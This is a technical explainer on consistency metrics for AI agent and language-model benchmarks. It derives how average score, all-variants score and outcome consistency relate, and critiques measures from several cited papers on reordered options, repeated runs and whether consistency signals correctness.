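*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* sorts tasks into those that an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. The same sorting works for variants. Let A be the all-variants score, a the average score, and C outcome consistency. The remaining tasks, a share of 1 − C, are mixed, and m is the average share of variants that the system passes on them. Fully passed tasks contribute A to the average score, fully failed tasks contribute nothing, and mixed tasks contribute (1 − C)m. Therefore

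$$a=A+(1-C)\,m\qquad\text{and so}\qquad A=a-(1-C)\,m$$

This holds for any set of results with the same number of variants per task. In the 100-task example, Agent 1 has an average of 80%, a consistency of 75%, and an 80% pass rate on its mixed tasks, so A = 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 60%. Agent 2 has a consistency of 100%, which means it has no mixed tasks, so its all-variants score equals its average, 60%.

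The identity also applies to repeated runs. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 had almost the same average on the Thinkingbox business tasks, and both passed about half of their runs on mixed tasks. But Astra's outcome consistency was 75% and Kimi K3's was 20%. Requiring success in all 20 runs therefore lowered Astra's score by 13 points and Kimi K3's by 44.

With two variants, a mixed task always has one pass and one failure, so m is one half and

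$$A=a-\frac{1-C}{2}$$

Any two of the three numbers then determine the third. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about 92.4% over the original and vaguer HumanEval prompts and solved 88.4% of the problems in both versions. Its results therefore differed on about 8% of the problems, so its consistency was about 92%. The same calculation for LiveCodeBench gives 89%. The two consistencies are close, although the average score on LiveCodeBench was only 50.5%.

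With more than two variants, m can be anything from 1/s to (s − 1)/s, so a and C no longer determine A. The agents below both have an average score of 80% and a consistency of 75%.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with all five variants passed | 60 | 75 |
| Tasks with four of five passed | 25 | 0 |
| Tasks with one of five passed | 0 | 25 |
| Tasks with none passed | 15 | 0 |
| All-variants score | 60% | 75% |

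These two agents are the extremes. Any system with the same average and consistency over five variants has an all-variants score between 60% and 75%.

If only the average is known, the limits are wider:

$$\max\bigl(0,\;1-s(1-a)\bigr)\;\le\;A\;\le\;a$$

An average of 95% on 100 tasks with five variants each means 25 failures among 500 results. If the failures are all the variants of five tasks, the other 95 tasks pass fully and the all-variants score, A, is 95%. If each failure falls on a different task, 25 tasks fail and A is 75%. At the same average, the upper limit on A is 95% for any number of variants per task, s, but the lower limit falls to 50% with ten variants and to zero with 20.

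### Worst accuracy for reordered answers

Language models sometimes change their answer to a multiple-choice question when the options appear in a different order. Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, propose a measure for this called worst accuracy. For one question,

$$\text{WAcc}=\mathbf{1}[m_1=y]\,\prod_{j}\mathbf{1}[m_1=m_j]$$

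where y is the correct option, m_j is the option that the model chooses under ordering j, and **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first factor checks whether the model is right under the first ordering, and the product checks whether it chooses the same option under every other. The result is 1 only if the model is right every time, so its average over all questions is the all-variants score.

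Accuracy and consistency must be multiplied question by question, not as averages. A model with 80% accuracy under the first ordering and 80% answer consistency can have a worst accuracy anywhere from 60% to 80%, not necessarily the 64% that multiplying the averages gives. It is 80% if the model's first-ordering errors are exactly the questions where its answer changes, and 60% if the model is right under the first ordering on all of those questions.

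Two other measures in the paper are consistency measures under different names. The fluctuation rate is the share of questions on which the answer changes at least once, which equals one minus answer consistency. The sensitivity gap is the share of questions answered correctly under at least one ordering, minus worst accuracy. This difference is the share of questions answered correctly under some orderings but not others, so one minus the gap is outcome consistency.

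The paper also includes strong accuracy, which gives partial credit for agreement with a correct first answer. Goliakova and colleagues say it equals worst accuracy when there are two orderings. But their printed formula also compares the first ordering with itself, so it gives half credit when the model is right under the first ordering and wrong under the second. The published results for the two measures are identical with two orderings, which suggests the actual calculation left out the first ordering's comparison with itself.

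Four options can be ordered in 24 ways and five in 120. Goliakova and colleagues tested ten open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on every ordering, using 17 sets of questions. They checked how well each measure, calculated from only a few orderings, tracked the fluctuation rate over all orderings. The table gives R², which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship. In a cyclic set, the options rotate one place at a time, so the set has as many orderings as options.

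| Orderings tested | Average accuracy | Worst accuracy | Outcome consistency | Answer consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and reversed | 0.873 | 0.870 | 0.640 | 0.829 |
| Two random | 0.881 | 0.831 | 0.235 | 0.479 |
| Cyclic set | 0.877 | 0.923 | 0.896 | 0.953 |
| Random set of the same size | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.866 | 0.941 |

Two orderings are too few for either consistency measure, and the choice of pair matters a lot. A random pair may leave some options in the same place, which would hide a model's preference for a position. With a cyclic set, answer consistency does best, as expected, because the target is answer consistency over more orderings.

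Worst accuracy performs best, by a small margin, when a measure also has to track accuracy on the original ordering. Its combined R² with a cyclic set is 0.942, compared with 0.932 for average accuracy and 0.925 for answer consistency. The average probability that a model assigns to the correct option has an R² of about 0.89 with the full fluctuation rate, and additional orderings barely change this value.

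Worst accuracy over four orderings can be higher than worst accuracy over all 24, but never lower, so a few orderings can give too high a value even when R² is high. Part of every correlation probably comes from question difficulty, because models tend to be both less accurate and less stable on hard questions.

### Graded measures of consistency

Outcome consistency treats a task with four passes out of five the same as one with two. The Princeton measure of the same name distinguishes between them. Rabanser and colleagues run each unchanged task K times and calculate

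$$\text{outcome consistency (Princeton)}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\bigl(2\hat{p}_i-1\bigr)^2$$

where N is the number of tasks and p̂ is the share of runs that succeed on a task. Pass-or-fail results have a variance of p̂(1 − p̂), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), which equals (2p̂ − 1)². The value is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when they split evenly. The measure captures run-to-run variation, unlike the same study's prompt-robustness ratio, but the formula would work equally well for variants.

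Four readers found a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, according to the final version of the paper. The final version doesn't describe the mistake, but its appendix still refers to dividing by the largest variance possible "at a given accuracy level". For a single task, that maximum equals the task's own variance, p̂(1 − p̂), so the ratio would be 1 for every task with both successes and failures. An agent with four successes in five runs would then get the same consistency score, zero, as one with two. If the preprint used this ratio, its consistency figures are not comparable with the corrected ones.

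The corrected measure still tends to be too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run has a true value of 0, but with five runs it scores 0.20 on average.

This measure partly depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. The average of (2p̂ − 1)² is never below (2a − 1)², so an agent with 5% accuracy scores at least 0.81. They found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. Consistent failure could also raise the smaller models' scores.

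Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* lists one agent with 34.7% accuracy and another with 71.5%, both with an outcome consistency of 0.70. If these figures use the corrected formula with five runs per task, the less accurate agent solved at most 25% of tasks in all five runs, while the other solved between about 34% and 61%.

*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency with a U-statistic, which here means the average similarity over all pairs of outputs from the same task. Each pair's similarity is between 0 and 1. In the paper's experiments, it is 1 if both runs pass or both fail, and 0 otherwise. For example, four passes and one failure form ten pairs, of which six agree, so the value is 0.6.

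| Variants passed out of five | All outcomes alike | (2p̂ − 1)² | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Agent 1, average over 100 tasks | 75% | 84% | 90% |

All three measures are the same when there are two variants. With five, pairwise agreement can't fall below 0.4, so a value of 0.6 means much less consistency than it seems to.

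Pairwise agreement and the average score together determine the all-variants score for two variants, because the two-variant identity applies to every pair. If U is pairwise agreement, then

$$A_{2}=a-\frac{1-U}{2}$$

For Agent 1, this gives 0.8 − 0.1/2 = 75%, its score for s = 2. Its score for all five variants remains unknown.

This calculation requires a and U to come from the same runs, and Raj and colleagues' figures apparently do not. In one experiment, the model Kimi-K2, running in the OpenHands scaffold, had to call functions in XML instead of JSON. It produced malformed XML, and its accuracy was 0.001 with a consistency of 0.345. Consistency across the XML runs alone would be close to 1, since nearly all of them failed, so the low value must come from comparisons with the original JSON format. If every pair compares an XML run with a JSON run, the agent solved about 65.5% of tasks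 in JSON.

The same agent had an accuracy of 0.253 and a consistency of 0.605 on SWE-bench Verified when it had to fetch the issue from a simulated issue tracker. A reader would also need its success rate on the original tasks to work out how many tasks it solved both ways.

Raj and colleagues also test statistically whether an agent is perfectly consistent. A single disagreement is enough to rule that out, so a significant result gives little information about how inconsistent the agent is. In their theory, they assume that changing the prompt does not change the distribution of outputs, which makes all disagreement run-to-run variation. The test therefore cannot isolate the effect of a new wording.

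### Consistent answers that are wrong

When evaluators have no answer key, they sometimes treat consistency as a sign of correctness. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested this in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, using 800 finance questions, mostly multiple-choice questions from professional exams. The two models they tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the questions and did not grade other answers, despite the paper's title. The researchers changed each question in up to ten ways, including paraphrasing, translation and reordering the options. For each kind of change, they made three variants and scored the agreement among the answers to the original and the three variants, counting 0.8 or higher as consistent.

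| | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones, but consistent answers were so common that they still accounted for 60% of all errors. Keeping only the consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

About 89.7% of the cases were consistent and 5.2% were consistently wrong, so 84.5% were consistently right. That last figure is approximately an all-variants score over the original and three variants of one kind. It is not exact, partly because one kind of change negates the question, which changes the correct answer.

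Xiang Zhang and colleagues report that 77.7% of the consistent errors were identical across all variants, and that the number of consistent errors hardly depended on the threshold. They interpret both results as signs of a stable preference for particular wrong answers, but the scoring method largely guarantees them. When four multiple-choice answers split three to one, the score is 0.59, so any threshold above that requires all four to be the same. The counts fit this explanation, since 942 of the consistent errors were identical across variants and 942 were on multiple-choice questions. The 77.7% therefore seems to be the share of consistent errors that came from multiple-choice questions.

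A second model catches only some of these errors. Of the 4,264 cases that both models answered, both were consistently wrong on 159, compared with about 45 expected if they had failed independently. The overlap could come from questions that are hard for both models or from mistakes in the answer key.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, studied repeated runs of search agents on unchanged questions. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article, ten times. Mehta measured consistency by the agents' actions rather than their answers, and counted an agent as consistent on a question if it used at most two different sequences of actions in the ten runs. Depending on the model, agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they were consistent, and 41% to 65% of the time on questions where they used four or more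 sequences.

The difference in accuracy between consistent and inconsistent questions depends on how hard the questions are. The table shows accuracy on consistent questions minus accuracy on inconsistent ones, in percentage points. Hard questions are the 36 on which the four models' average accuracy was below 40%. Text matching accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer or is contained in it, while word overlap also accepts close variants.

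| Model | All questions | Easy questions | Hard, text matching | Hard, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | +17.6 | +11.2 | −5.6 | +8.9 |
| GPT-5 | +32.8 | +6.8 | +8.9 | +16.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +26.1 | −0.5 | −5.8 | +9.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +45.3 | +16.5 | −4.2 | +11.5 |

With text matching, three of the four models were less accurate on the hard questions they answered consistently than on those they answered inconsistently. Mehta attributes this reversal to the matching rule, which rejected answers such as "Pasek and Paul" because the reference was "Pasek & Paul". Each model was also consistent on only 9 to 20 hard questions, so one answer changes its accuracy on them by 5 to 11 points.

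Consistent agents were still usually wrong on hard questions. Text matching marked 52 of the 61 consistent cases as wrong, and about 70% of those 52 were real errors, or roughly 60% of all 61 cases. This partly follows from Mehta's definition of hard questions as those the models usually got wrong. Still, equally consistent agents can be very likely or very unlikely to be right.

Agreement between runs was more useful for deciding when to answer than for choosing the answer. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87–88% for three of the models, which then answered 54% to 62% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro gained only about one point.

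### Which numbers determine the others

The table shows what a reader can work out from two published numbers. The ranges are for Agent 1's results over five variants.

| Known | To find | Two variants | More than two variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score and outcome consistency | All-variants score | Exact | Range (60% to 75%) |
| Average and all-variants scores | Outcome consistency | Exact | Range (60% to 75%) |
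| All-variants score and outcome consistency | Average score | Exact | Range (65% to 80%) |
| All-variants score and share of tasks with at least one pass | Outcome consistency | Exact | Exact |
| Average score and pairwise agreement | All-variants score | Exact | Exact only for s = 2 |

One exception is that, for any number of variants, the average and all-variants scores are equal if and only if outcome consistency is 100%.

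Answer consistency cannot replace outcome consistency in this table. Suppose a system averages 50% over two wordings and has an answer consistency of 50%. It may be right on both wordings of half the questions and give two different wrong answers to each of the others, for an all-variants score of 50%. Or it may be right on both wordings of a quarter of the questions, repeat a wrong answer on another quarter, and be right on one wording of the remaining half, for an all-variants score of 25%. A reader has to know how many of the consistent answers are wrong to get the all-variants score from answer consistency.
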